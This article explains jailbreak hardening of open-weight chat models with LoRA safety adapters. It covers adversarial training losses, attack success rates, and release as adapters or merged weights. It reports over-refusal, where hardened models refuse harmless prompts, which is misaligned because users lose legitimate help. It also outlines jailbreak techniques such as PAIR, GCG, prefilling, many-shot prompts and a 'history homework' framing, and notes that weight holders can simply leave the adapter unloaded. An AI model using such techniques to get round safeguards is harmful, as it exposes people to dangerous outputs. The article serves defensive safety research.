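# Releasing jailbreak hardening as separable safety adapters on open-weight models

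## Open weights, jailbreaks and low-rank adapters

Jailbreak hardening is extra training that teaches a chat model to keep refusing harmful requests even when users word them to get around its refusals. Developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. They can publish the additional weights as a separate file, called a safety adapter, or merge them into the model before publishing it. The choice matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot control which files people load.

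### Open-weight models and refusal

The weights of a language model are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights other people can download, run and change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) orders models by how much access outsiders have: none, use through a chat application or programming interface, downloadable weights, and weights released with the training data and code. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models. Most open-weight releases are not open source, because the developer withholds the training code and data. After a release, the developer cannot recall the copies, and a later fix reaches only the people who choose to install it.

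Pre-training on large amounts of text gives a model its knowledge, some of it dangerous, and little tendency to withhold any of it. The model later learns to refuse through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Developers show the model good answers and reward the outputs that human raters prefer. Where the examples include harmful requests, the preferred output is a refusal. The resulting tendency to refuse is spread through the weights, not stored as a list of forbidden topics for the software to consult. Many services also screen prompts and answers with filters, but those are separate programs, and whoever runs the model decides whether to use them.

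A jailbreak is an input written to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Bengio and colleagues give several examples: putting the request into Morse code, translating it into a language that is scarce in the training data, preceding it with a series of compliant answers to other harmful questions, or splitting it into harmless-looking parts and asking for each in a new conversation. Other jailbreaks come from automated search. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies. In GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an optimiser appends a string of word fragments to the request and swaps them one by one, keeping the swaps that make the harmful answer more probable.

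### Adversarial training

Hardening usually takes the form of adversarial training, which means training on the inputs that currently defeat the model. In each round, a search looks for the change to a harmful prompt that makes the harmful answer most likely while the weights stay fixed. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model is more likely to refuse the altered prompt and less likely to give the harmful answer. The next search runs against the updated model. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) uses one fixed sentence, "Sorry, I can't do that", as the right answer to every harmful prompt. Its method, CAT (continuous adversarial training), mixes in ordinary conversations because a model trained only on refusals may end up refusing everything. To reduce computation, CAT's search shifts the numerical vectors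 that represent words instead of looking for actual words. The whole training run uses about 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that searches over text. Latent adversarial training shifts vectors deeper inside the network. Repeating the search as the model changes matters, as a trial in *MIXAT* (2025) shows. MIXAT combines rewritten prompts with CAT's shifted vectors. When its search ran only once, against the original model, the share of harmful requests that at least one attack could get through on Llama3-8B, a Meta chat model, rose from 25% to 55%.

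### Measuring attacks and over-refusal

The usual measure of jailbreak resistance is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that draw a harmful answer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) identifies the parts that go into it, which are a set of base harmful prompts, a transformation that turns each one into a jailbreak, a target system with settings such as its system prompt and sampling temperature, and a human or automatic judge that marks each response 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The ASR is the average of those marks, and changing any of the parts can change it. If one study counts a prompt as broken when any of fifty tries succeeds and another allows a single try, their ASRs measure different things. The paper therefore accepts a comparison only where both figures estimate comparable quantities and the prompts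 and judge measure those quantities accurately.

Results for Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model with seven billion parameters, show how much measured robustness depends on how successful attacks are counted. *MIXAT* reports seven kinds of attack on a CAT-hardened copy, using 40 harmful requests. No single kind succeeded on more than 42.5% of the requests, but for 70% of them at least one of the seven worked, and a determined attacker would try them all. With only 40 requests, each success changes the ASR by 2.5 points, and three separate runs of PAIR against this same model gave 42.5%, 17.5% and 5%. A ten-point gap between two moderately robust models is therefore weak evidence that one is safer than the other when the sample is this small.

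A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but would be useless, so a second measure, the over-refusal rate, gives the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program that shares its wording with violent requests. Papers differ in how they decide what counts as a refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues checked by hand the answers to 40 innocuous requests, such as "Tell me a story", phrased in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 to judge from the request and the response whether a refusal was unwarranted. Some papers instead report the share of harmless prompts that the model answers, so a higher number means less over-refusal.

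Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless prompts, and unsafe answers to harmful ones. On one of their test sets, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of the harmless prompts and answered 0.30% of the harmful ones unsafely, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and answered 29.71% unsafely. Airavata-7B, an Indian model, did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%. The two automatic judges in the audit agreed closely about over-refusal but much less about harm, so the figures for unsafe answers deserve less confidence.

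Hardening can still make a model refuse more harmless prompts. Comparing the same model before and after hardening shows this clearly, because it avoids the many training differences between models from different developers. MIXAT training cut the share of requests that at least one attack could break on Llama3-8B from 90% to 25%, but the share of harmless prompts that the model answered on XSTest, a standard over-refusal test, fell from 98% to 40%. The effect also varies a good deal with the random seed. Three MIXAT runs on Zephyr-7B that differed only in their seed produced models that answered 88.4%, 74% and 62.8% of the harmless prompts.

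### Two adversaries

The discussion so far concerns adversaries who can only send prompts, such as a chatbot's customers. A weight holder has a copy of the weights and controls the software that runs them, so they can tamper with the model without needing a clever prompt. According to Bengio and colleagues, they can fine-tune the model on harmful examples, delete the code that implements a safeguard, or undo earlier safety training.

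A jailbreaker changes the model's input, while an adversary who has the weights can change the model itself. GCG is an attack on the input, even though its optimiser needs the model's gradients (the measure of how each small change would affect the output) and therefore needs somebody's copy of the weights. The search produces a piece of text that a person with no access to the weights can paste into a chat window.

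Developers design and score jailbreak hardening against an adversary who can only send prompts. Adversarial training searches for inputs that break the model while keeping the weights fixed. All seven kinds of attack behind the MIXAT figures, from plain harmful requests to GCG suffixes, reach the model as text. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude attacks that rely on access to the weights from their account of the ASR, on the ground that such attacks need a different set-up. A model can therefore have an ASR of zero on prompts and still have no resistance to a weight holder, who may only need to leave the adapter unloaded. A single product can involve both adversaries. A firm that downloads an open-weight model and builds a public chatbot on it is a weight holder, while its customers can only send prompts, so hardening may protect the firm from its customers without constraining the firm.

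### Low-rank adaptation

Most of the numbers in a language model are stored in large tables called weight matrices, and each layer multiplies its input by these matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) conjectured that the change needed for a new task is much simpler than the matrix itself and could be expressed with far fewer numbers.

Take a layer whose original matrix is W₀, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀, so that training never touches it, and introduces two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W₀, so the two can be added. Before training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, which makes BA zero and leaves the model behaving exactly as it did. Training then changes only A and B. The layer that results works with the effective weight

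W = W₀ + λ(α/r)BA.

The number r is the rank. However large the layer, BA depends on at most r separate features of the input and changes the output along at most r separate directions. A higher rank allows a more elaborate correction but makes a larger file. The constant α sets how much the update contributes (*Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation*, 2025), and dividing by r lets a developer try another rank without retuning everything else. Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried and did not tune it further.

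The remaining symbol, λ, is the adapter strength, which is not in Hu and colleagues' formula. Anyone running the model can change it after training. At λ = 1 the adapter acts as its developer trained it, and at λ = 0 the layer's weights return to W₀. λ and α affect the model only through the product λα/r, so loading an adapter with half the α used in training has the same effect as setting λ to 0.5.

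A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At r = 64, B and A each have 4096 × 64 = 262,144 entries, so the adapter has 524,288, or one thirty-second as many as the original matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as r times the sum of the layer's input and output widths. It uses a rank of 8, which would mean 65,536 entries for this layer. The smaller count reduces storage and training requirements only while the factors are kept separate, because their product BA is a full 4096 by 4096 matrix that can alter every entry of W₀. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of matrix per layer at rank 4 and cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

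Jailbreak hardening came to use LoRA to save computation. Adversarial training has to run an attack at every step, which is computationally demanding, so Xhonneux and colleagues chose LoRA over full fine-tuning, which would have needed more computation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) follows their choice when it reproduces CAT for comparison. As a by-product, the hardening ends up in its own file, which a developer can release or withhold separately.

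### Two senses of "merging"

Writers on LoRA use the word "merging" for two different operations, and for a safety adapter the difference is large.

The first adds a single adapter into the model. Someone computes W₀ + (α/r)BA for each adapted layer and saves the sums as an ordinary model file of merged weights, which runs without A and B. Hu and colleagues recommend this step for deployment because the merged model runs as fast as one that never had an adapter. Apart from rounding, merging leaves the calculation the same and changes only where the numbers are stored. Anyone who still has A and B can subtract the update to recover W₀, which Hu and colleagues propose as a quick way to switch a model from one task to another.

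The second operation takes several adapters and applies them to one model together, by adding, averaging or otherwise mixing their updates. Mao, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models*, treat such mixing as a branch of research in its own right, whose aim is to have one model perform well across tasks. In the simplest case, with a safety adapter s and a task adapter t (one trained for a skill such as mathematics or coding), the effective weight is

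W = W₀ + λₛ(αₛ/rₛ)BₛAₛ + λₜ(αₜ/rₜ)BₜAₜ.

Combining adapters in this way produces a model that neither developer trained. Both updates act on the same input to the same layer, and the formula doesn't prevent the task update from counteracting the correction that produced the refusals. A person can also combine two adapters and then save the sum as merged weights. A model described only as "merged" on its page could therefore be either a hardened model exactly as its developer tested it or a mixture whose refusals nobody has measured.

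## What a jailbreak-hardening adapter contains

A jailbreak-hardening adapter consists of the matrices A and B for each adapted layer and a few settings, such as the rank and α. The matrices slightly change how the underlying model processes every input, including harmless ones, and the training loss determines the effect of this change. Most hardening methods add a loss that makes harmful answers less likely to one that keeps ordinary answers close to the underlying model's.

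### Targeted latent adversarial training

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces vectors of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models to refuse harmful requests while an optimiser disturbed these activations. Activations represent a prompt more abstractly than its words do, so the researchers hoped the training would change the computations that produce a harmful answer, regardless of the prompt's wording. Their method is "targeted" because the optimiser steers the model towards a particular harmful answer, whereas earlier, untargeted versions only steered it away from the desired answer.

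Each training example for jailbreak resistance consists of a harmful request x, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. Sheshadri and colleagues generated the requests with Mistral-7B, the harmful answers with Zephyr-7B and the refusals with a Llama-2 chat model instructed to refuse. They took a separate set of ordinary conversations, b, from UltraChat, a public collection.

Each training step begins with an inner search. The weights stay fixed while the search looks for a shift δ, added to the activations, that minimises

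L_attack = −log P(r | x, δ) − log(1 − P(c | x, δ)), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε.

The first term falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely, and the second as the refusal becomes less likely. The bound ε limits the size of the shift. Without it, the search would be pointless, because a large enough shift can force almost any output. Xhonneux and colleagues found that unbounded shifts to the word vectors broke every model they checked, hardened or not. The search uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves δ in the direction that lowers the loss and shrinks it back whenever it exceeds the bound. Sheshadri and colleagues applied shifts at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 at once, each with its own bound, and only at the positions of the prompt's words.

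An outer step then keeps δ in place and updates the weights to refuse anyway, by minimising the same kind of loss with the two answers swapped:

L_defence = −log P(c | x, δ) − log(1 − P(r | x, δ)).

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Sheshadri and colleagues guarded against blanket refusal with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. On the ordinary conversations, with no shift applied, it compares the next-word probabilities P of the model in training with the probabilities P₀ of a frozen copy of the original:

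L_benign = KL[P₀(· | b) ‖ P(· | b)].

The penalty is zero when the two models make identical predictions. For Llama-2, the authors instead trained directly on the answers in UltraChat. They found that the KL version generally worked better, and suggested that it may preserve a model's abilities when the sample answers are worse than its own.

Adversarial training in general solves a min-max problem. For trainable weights θ it can be written as

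min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x, δ, c; θ) ],

where L measures how badly the model does at producing the safe answer c. The targeted method replaces the inner maximum with a search for the harmful answer. If A and B are the only trainable weights, the whole problem becomes

min over A, B of the sum of L_defence(A, B, δ*) + L_benign(A, B), where δ* minimises L_attack for the current A and B.

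These formulas don't require LoRA, though LoRA makes the KL penalty convenient because switching the adapter off gives the frozen reference model. Sheshadri and colleagues say only that their jailbreak-resistant models were fine-tuned, but specify rank-64 LoRA for the knowledge-removal experiments in the same paper. Their jailbreak results show what the losses can achieve, and an adapter trained on the same losses might do somewhat better or worse.

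Training discards the shifts after using them, so the finished adapter contains only the weight changes that keep the model refusing when the shifts are applied. Sheshadri and colleagues hypothesised that their method removes the circuitry responsible for harmful behaviour, and concluded that their results support this but do not confirm it. A LoRA adapter can only counteract such circuitry, not literally remove it, because W₀ still contains everything the original model could do.

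### Other hardening losses

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) shifts the word vectors rather than the deeper activations. The first term of its loss raises the probability of a fixed refusal, the second lowers that of the harmful answer, and the third raises that of good answers to ordinary conversations. Xhonneux and colleagues put LoRA adapters on every linear layer and used seven ordinary examples for each harmful one. They capped the second term because it tended to dominate, and models that lowered the harmful answer's probability too far stopped answering harmless requests. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still describes CAT as combining an adversarial loss with a utility loss.

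Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced in 2024, act on the model's activations without searching for an attack. The loss penalises any similarity in direction between the adapted and original models' activations on harmful text, and any distance between them on ordinary text. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) summarises the effect as moving the representations that lead to harmful outputs towards incoherent or refusal-like ones. The adapter therefore learns to disrupt a harmful answer, and the user may see a refusal or nonsense instead. Mou and colleagues warn that such methods may lower the quality of a model's text.

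Representation Bending, published in 2025, also works on activations. Its loss rewards distance between the adapted and original activations on unsafe text and penalises it on safe text, so the adapter learns to separate the network's activations for the two kinds of input.

### Results with and without hardening

In 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after hardening. Their hardened model combined ordinary refusal training, CAT's shifts to the word vectors and the deeper shifts of latent adversarial training, so the results reflect all three together. They also tested refusal training alone. The table gives attack success rates as fractions (0.086 means 8.6%), followed by two measures of usefulness. The figures for the trained models are averages over three random seeds.

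| Test | Original model | Refusal training alone | Full hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 0.086 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| PAIR | 0.089 | 0.143 | 0.033 |
| Prefilling | 0.488 | 0.135 | 0.068 |
| AutoPrompt | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| GCG | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 0.165 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| Harmless requests answered | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| MMLU | 0.638 | 0.639 | 0.613 |

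In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. AutoPrompt uses gradients to search for trigger words, much as GCG does. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

Refusal training alone accounts for about five-sixths of the improvement on both prefilling and GCG. Adversarial training lowered the remaining attack success rates further and accounts for the whole loss on MMLU. It made the clearest difference on PAIR, where refusal training alone had left the model slightly easier to break than before. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the attacks mattered much more. When they trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with a related loss but no attacks, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 percentage points. With a single attack step per example, it fell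 by 62.5 points. The two studies used different models, data and losses, so how much of an adapter's resistance comes from plain refusal examples probably depends on the starting model and on what those examples contain.

The choice of grader also affects these figures. The table uses StrongREJECT, an automatic grader built on GPT-4o. When Sheshadri and colleagues scored the original Llama-3 model with the grader from the HarmBench test suite, GCG's success rate rose from 0.197 to 0.596 and PAIR's from 0.089 to 0.540. The hardened models still compared well with the alternatives under that grader. Sheshadri and colleagues also found ways past the hardened Llama-3 model by hand, including a prompt that presented a question about making an incendiary weapon as history homework.

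A year later, *MIXAT* retested the hardened Llama-3 checkpoint that Sheshadri and colleagues had released, using seven kinds of attack on 40 requests. The hardening reduced the success rate of every kind of attack, but at least one attack still succeeded on 40% of the requests, compared with 90% for the undefended model. GCG's success rate fell from 47.5% to zero. Attacks that reword the request remained more effective. PAIR's success rate fell from 67.5% to 20%, that of a set of persuasion techniques called PAP from 45% to 22.5%, and that of jailbreaks written by people from 82.5% to 25%.

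The retest also revealed over-refusal that the original evaluation had barely detected. The released checkpoint answered 63.6% of the harmless prompts on XSTest, while the undefended model answered 98.0%. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that their hardened model answered 99.8% of harmless requests. GPT-4 had written those requests in the style of the harmful training prompts, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. XSTest deliberately uses harmless questions that look dangerous. The same checkpoint answered all 40 of Xhonneux and colleagues' innocuous requests. Its over-refusal is concentrated on prompts that resemble harmful ones, so a test without such prompts will miss it.

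Scores on the MMLU exam can also fail to reveal refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that standard MMLU testing omits the chat template, the formatting that marks a message as coming from a user, although a deployed chatbot always uses it. When they added the template, Zephyr-7B refused none of 5,700 MMLU questions and the CAT-hardened version refused 217. A small drop in a standard MMLU score may therefore understate what users would notice.

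MIXAT could not reproduce the released model's robustness with the public code. For 67.5% of requests, at least one attack succeeded against the retrained version, although that version answered 84.4% of the XSTest prompts. Two adapters trained with the same named method may therefore differ considerably in robustness, so a user needs test results for the specific adapter.

### Whether safety is a separable addition

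LoRA stores the hardening in a separate file, but it would do the same with an update that ruined the model. Only measurements can support the stronger claim that a safety adapter acts independently of the rest of the model, adding refusals without affecting other abilities. Two papers from 2025 report such measurements.

Mou and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning by training Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B chat models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses, without any ordinary conversations. On Llama-3.1, LoRA cut the attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, from 18.30% to 0.45%, while the MMLU score fell from 54.48 to 53.49. Full fine-tuning on the same data cut the attack success rate to 0.05% but lowered the MMLU score to 9.34. Mou and colleagues read the fully fine-tuned models' answers and found frequent refusals of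 harmless instructions, so at least part of that drop is due to over-refusal rather than lost knowledge. Adding ordinary data to full fine-tuning restored the MMLU score but left the attack success rate at 15.30%.

Results on the other models were similar but more varied. LoRA lowered Qwen's attack success rate from 40.05% to 7.80% and its score on a mathematics test from 71.2 to 70.2. On Mistral, the attack success rate fell from 56.70% to 7.15%, but MMLU fell from 56.81 to 53.36 and the score for open-ended conversation dropped by about 5%. LoRA also did not guarantee strong hardening. Qwen's attack success rate was still 29.40% when LoRA was combined with direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

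To explain why LoRA did so little damage, Mou and colleagues measured how much the safety update overlaps with the original weights. Singular value decomposition gives a set of perpendicular input directions for any weight matrix, and a number for how strongly the matrix responds to each. They took the eight strongest input directions of the update, V_Δ, and the eight strongest of the original matrix, V₀, and computed V_ΔᵀV₀. Each of the 64 entries compares one direction from each set, with 0 meaning that they are perpendicular and 1 that they coincide. The largest entries were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. Mou and colleagues conclude that LoRA places safety in a subspace nearly orthogonal to the model's own.

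That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.016. The largest of 64 such values would be about 0.04, and the largest across all of a model's layers would be higher. An overlap below 0.1 is therefore close to what chance would produce. It shows that LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, avoided the original matrix's strongest directions, but it is weak evidence that safety has a special place in the weights.

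The accompanying derivation has a related gap. It splits an input into a part x₀ that the original weights use and a part x_Δ that the update uses, then treats W₀x_Δ as close to zero because the overlap is low. This would follow if the original matrix responded only to its eight strongest directions. Weight matrices in language models usually respond to thousands, so W₀ still acts on the part of the input that the adapter uses. The layer outputs the sum W₀x + BAx, and every later layer processes that sum, so an update that has little effect on most prompts can still interact with the rest of the model whenever it is active.

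Mou and colleagues found more direct evidence of a selective effect by comparing the original and trained models' activations on 400 instructions, some harmless and some jailbreaks. Compared with full fine-tuning, LoRA refusal training changed activations less on harmless inputs and more on jailbreaks, even though it changed the weights more in most layers. They also trained finance and coding adapters on Llama-3.1. Both overlapped more with the original weights than the safety adapter did, and both harmed general performance more. None of the paper's usefulness tests, which cover conversation, knowledge, mathematics and code, consists of harmless prompts that look harmful, so the selectivity it reports is between jailbreaks and clearly ordinary requests.

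In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) tested whether low-rank updates (LoRA) could make reasoning models safer without weakening their reasoning. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and earlier work had found that teaching them to refuse makes them worse at reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on harmful questions paired with refusals. They then measured safety on two sets of harmful questions and reasoning on tests of mathematics, science and programming. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to the original level, with slight drops in some cases, such as the 14B model's programming scores.

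A rank-1 update was enough. It depends on one feature of a layer's input and changes the output along one direction, which takes 8,192 numbers for a 4096 by 4096 matrix. Adapting only the up-projection, one of the three matrices in each feed-forward block, worked about as well as adapting all three. In the 14B model, adapting the up-projection in 16 middle layers out of 48 worked nearly as well as adapting it in every layer.

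Full fine-tuning spread its changes across far more directions for the same gain in safety. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured this with the stable rank, which divides the sum of a matrix's squared singular values by the largest of those squares. The stable rank is 1 for a matrix that acts along a single direction and 50 for one that acts equally along fifty. In most layers of the 14B model, the change from full fine-tuning had a stable rank between about 40 and 100. Much of that change was evidently unnecessary for refusing, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman blame it for the lost reasoning ability.

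An update this small cannot hold a definition of harm or the wording of a refusal, so it must draw on what the underlying model already represents, such as whether a request is dangerous and how to refuse politely. Low rank therefore suggests that a safety adapter is a small adjustment to what the model can already do, rather than a self-contained module that would work the same way in any model.

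Xue and Mirzasoleiman also offer a theory of when LoRA should preserve other abilities. In a simplified linear model, they show that the error LoRA causes on the original task is at most roughly

C × (r − r_s) / D,

where r is the adapter's rank, r_s is the rank the safety task needs (with r at least as large), D is the stable rank of the original task and C is a constant that sets the scale. Choosing too high a rank does little harm if the original ability is spread over many directions. The proof assumes from the outset that the original task and the safety task use input directions at right angles to each other. It explains what would follow if safety were separable in this way, and cannot serve as evidence that it is.

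The authors also report that LoRA failed to give a good compromise between safety and instruction following on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model without special reasoning training. They suggest that following instructions involves fewer directions than reasoning and is therefore easier to disturb. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Mou and colleagues' results, since their models were also ordinary chat models and mostly kept their abilities. The difference could come from model size, training data or the tests used, and neither paper separates these factors.

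The two papers also differ in what they trained models to refuse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman excluded jailbreaks from their study, so their rank-1 result concerns refusing plain harmful questions. Mou and colleagues did train and test on jailbreaks, and found that very low ranks reduced general performance somewhat more than higher ranks did and that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did best at rank 16. Neither paper trained against an adversary that adapts to the model as it changes, which is what CAT and latent adversarial training do. For adapters trained that way, the available results are evidence against independence. In *MIXAT*'s tests, CAT hardening cut the share of XSTest prompts that Llama3-8B answered from 98.0% to 48.4%, and increasing the strength of a CAT adapter on Zephyr-7B lowered both attack success and usefulness.

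## Adapter file or merged weights

A developer can publish a safety adapter as a separate file, as merged weights, or both. A learned prefix is a smaller alternative that adds a few trained vectors before each prompt without changing any weight matrix. The model should resist jailbreaks about equally well whether the adapter is separate or merged, if people load it correctly and rounding error is small. The choice mostly affects what people download, how they update and check it, and which mistakes they can make.

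### Published releases

Developers have released both adapter files and full models on Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models. Under the account name LLM-LAT, Sheshadri and colleagues offer a full model with eight billion parameters, robust-llama3-8b-instruct, and six other Llama-3 releases with "jailbreak-robust" in their names. One of the six, *llama3-8b-instruct-rt-jailbreak-robust3*, consists of a 520 MB weights file and an 822-byte configuration file, the usual pair for a LoRA adapter. This is evidence that the researchers used LoRA for at least some of their jailbreak-resistant models, which their paper did not settle.

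Three of the six adapter names contain "lat" and three contain "rt". These probably stand for latent adversarial training and the plain refusal training that the paper used as a comparison, with one adapter per random seed. If so, someone who picks an "rt" adapter because it is labeled "jailbreak-robust" gets the weaker treatment. *MIXAT* retested the full model, not any of the six adapters, so its results don't carry over to them.

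ContinuousAT, an account for models hardened with CAT, started with adapters and later added full models. Its *Llama-2-7B-CAT* is a 640 MB adapter, and by September 2025 the account also listed *Llama3-8B-IT-CAT*, a model with eight billion parameters. The security company Gray Swan AI released its circuit-breaker model, *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR*, only as merged weights, in four large files. AIM Intelligence, another security company, published Representation Bending as both adapters and merged weights for a Llama 3 model and a Mistral model.

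| Repository | Form | Size of weights |
|---|---|---|
| RepBend_Llama3_8B_LoRA | Separate adapter | 81.3 MB |
| llama3-8b-instruct-rt-jailbreak-robust3 | Separate adapter | 520 MB |
| Llama-2-7B-CAT | Separate adapter | 640 MB |
| RepBend_Llama3_8B | Merged weights | about 16 GB |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR | Merged weights | about 16 GB |

Developers also release other defences as adapters. Researchers including two from Meta's SecAlign project published *Meta-SecAlign-8B*, a LoRA adapter that defends Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against prompt injection. In this type of attack, the attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page.

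### Working out the file size

A LoRA adapter's size follows from its rank and the matrices it covers. Each layer of Llama-3-8B has seven projection matrices, four in the attention block and three in the feed-forward block. The sum of the input and output widths, which sets the parameter count at a given rank, is 8,192 for the query and output matrices, 5,120 for the key and value matrices, and 18,432 for each feed-forward matrix. At rank 64, an adapter on all four attention matrices and two of the feed-forward matrices therefore has

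64 × (8,192 + 8,192 + 5,120 + 5,120 + 18,432 + 18,432) = 4,063,232

parameters per layer, or 130,023,424 across 32 layers. At 4 bytes each they take up 520 MB, the listed size of the LLM-LAT file.

The match makes those settings likely but does not prove them, since rank 128 at 2 bytes per parameter would give the same total. The file's uploader, abhayesian, has published related adapters with different settings. The configuration file for *LLama3_HarmBench_LAT_3* is also exactly 822 bytes long, but its weights are only 260 MB, which would fit either rank 32 at 4 bytes or rank 64 at 2 bytes. *LLama3_HarmBench_LAT_17* is configured with rank 64, an α of 8 and only five matrices per layer, which would take about 369 MB at 4 bytes. A user can be sure of an adapter's rank and modules only by reading its configuration file.

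The same arithmetic works for Llama-2-7B-CAT. A rank-64 adapter on all seven weight matrices in each layer of Llama-2-7B has 159,907,840 parameters, or 640 MB at 4 bytes each. This agrees with Xhonneux and colleagues' statement that they adapted every linear layer.

A full Llama-3-8B model has about 8.03 billion parameters and takes up 16 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, roughly 31 times the size of the LLM-LAT adapter. New users save nothing with the adapter because they also need the underlying model, but it saves a lot for people who already have that model, want several variants of it, or need a later version of the hardening.

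### Updating, serving and auditing

About a month after first uploading the merged model *RepBend_Llama3_8B*, AIM Intelligence replaced three of its four weights files, and anyone who wanted the new version had to download those 14.9 GB again. The weights in the company's adapter version, *RepBend_Llama3_8B_LoRA*, take up 81.3 MB, so replacing them would have required about 1/180 as much data. Publishing both forms also creates a risk that they stop matching. AIM Intelligence uploaded the adapter only once, around the time of the merged model's second upload, so an early copy of the merged model may not correspond to the adapter.

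If the adapter is separate, a developer can change the model's behaviour by editing the adapter's configuration file without replacing the weights, so two people with identical adapter weights may have different models. ContinuousAT edited the configuration of Llama-2-7B-CAT about two months after uploading its weights. The file is only 702 bytes, but it contains α, which affects how strongly the adapter acts. With the rank-64 settings that abhayesian published, the software multiplies BA by α/r = 8/64, or 0.125. Someone who lost that file and assumed that α equalled the rank would run the adapter at eight times its intended strength.

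Separate adapters also save memory on a server that offers several variants of a model. Ten merged versions of Llama-3-8B need about 160 GB. One copy of the base model with ten 520 MB adapters needs about 21 GB, and the server can apply a different adapter to each request. But separate adapters slow inference, because the server has to calculate the adapter's contribution in an extra step that merging eliminates. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) measured this slowdown on Llama-2-7B. A rank-16 adapter added 24% to the inference overhead and a rank-1 adapter added 22.5%, so reducing the rank barely helped.

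A separate adapter helps an auditor mainly by isolating the change. The configuration lists the altered matrices, A and B give the size of the change in each, and the auditor can run the same prompts with the adapter on and off. With merged weights, the auditor first has to find the exact original model and subtract its weights. But a merged release is easier to identify. A user can check the files' checksums to confirm that they have the model the developer tested, whereas an adapter's user has to match the underlying model, the adapter and the configuration.

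Documentation can also get lost when other companies host a merged model. In *LLM-LAT/robust-llama3-8b-instruct* (2024), the commercial host Featherless describes LLM-LAT's full model as suitable for general language tasks and notes that its model card gives no training details or benchmarks. A customer relying on that description would have little reason to think the model differed from ordinary Llama 3.

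### Loading errors

A programmer can forget to attach a separate adapter, which cannot happen with merged weights. The example code in AIM Intelligence's *RepBend Llama3 8B LoRA* uses PEFT, a software library for attaching adapters. It loads the tokeniser (the component that splits text into word fragments) from the adapter's repository, then loads Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and attaches the adapter in a further call. Without that last call, the program still runs and produces fluent answers, but from the original model. The program also downloads the tokeniser from the adapter's repository, so the repository's name in a log does not prove that the adapter is active.

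Asking a harmful question directly would probably miss the error, because the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refuses most such requests. A check based on refusals therefore needs jailbreaks known to work on the original model, such as prefilling attacks. A simpler check is to compare the next-word probabilities for any prompt with and without the adapter. If they are identical, the adapter is not doing anything.

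This mistake can also happen on servers that offer several adapters. Each request typically has to name its adapter, and a request that names only the underlying model gets an unhardened answer. An operator can reduce the risk by choosing the adapter on the server instead of leaving the choice to each application.

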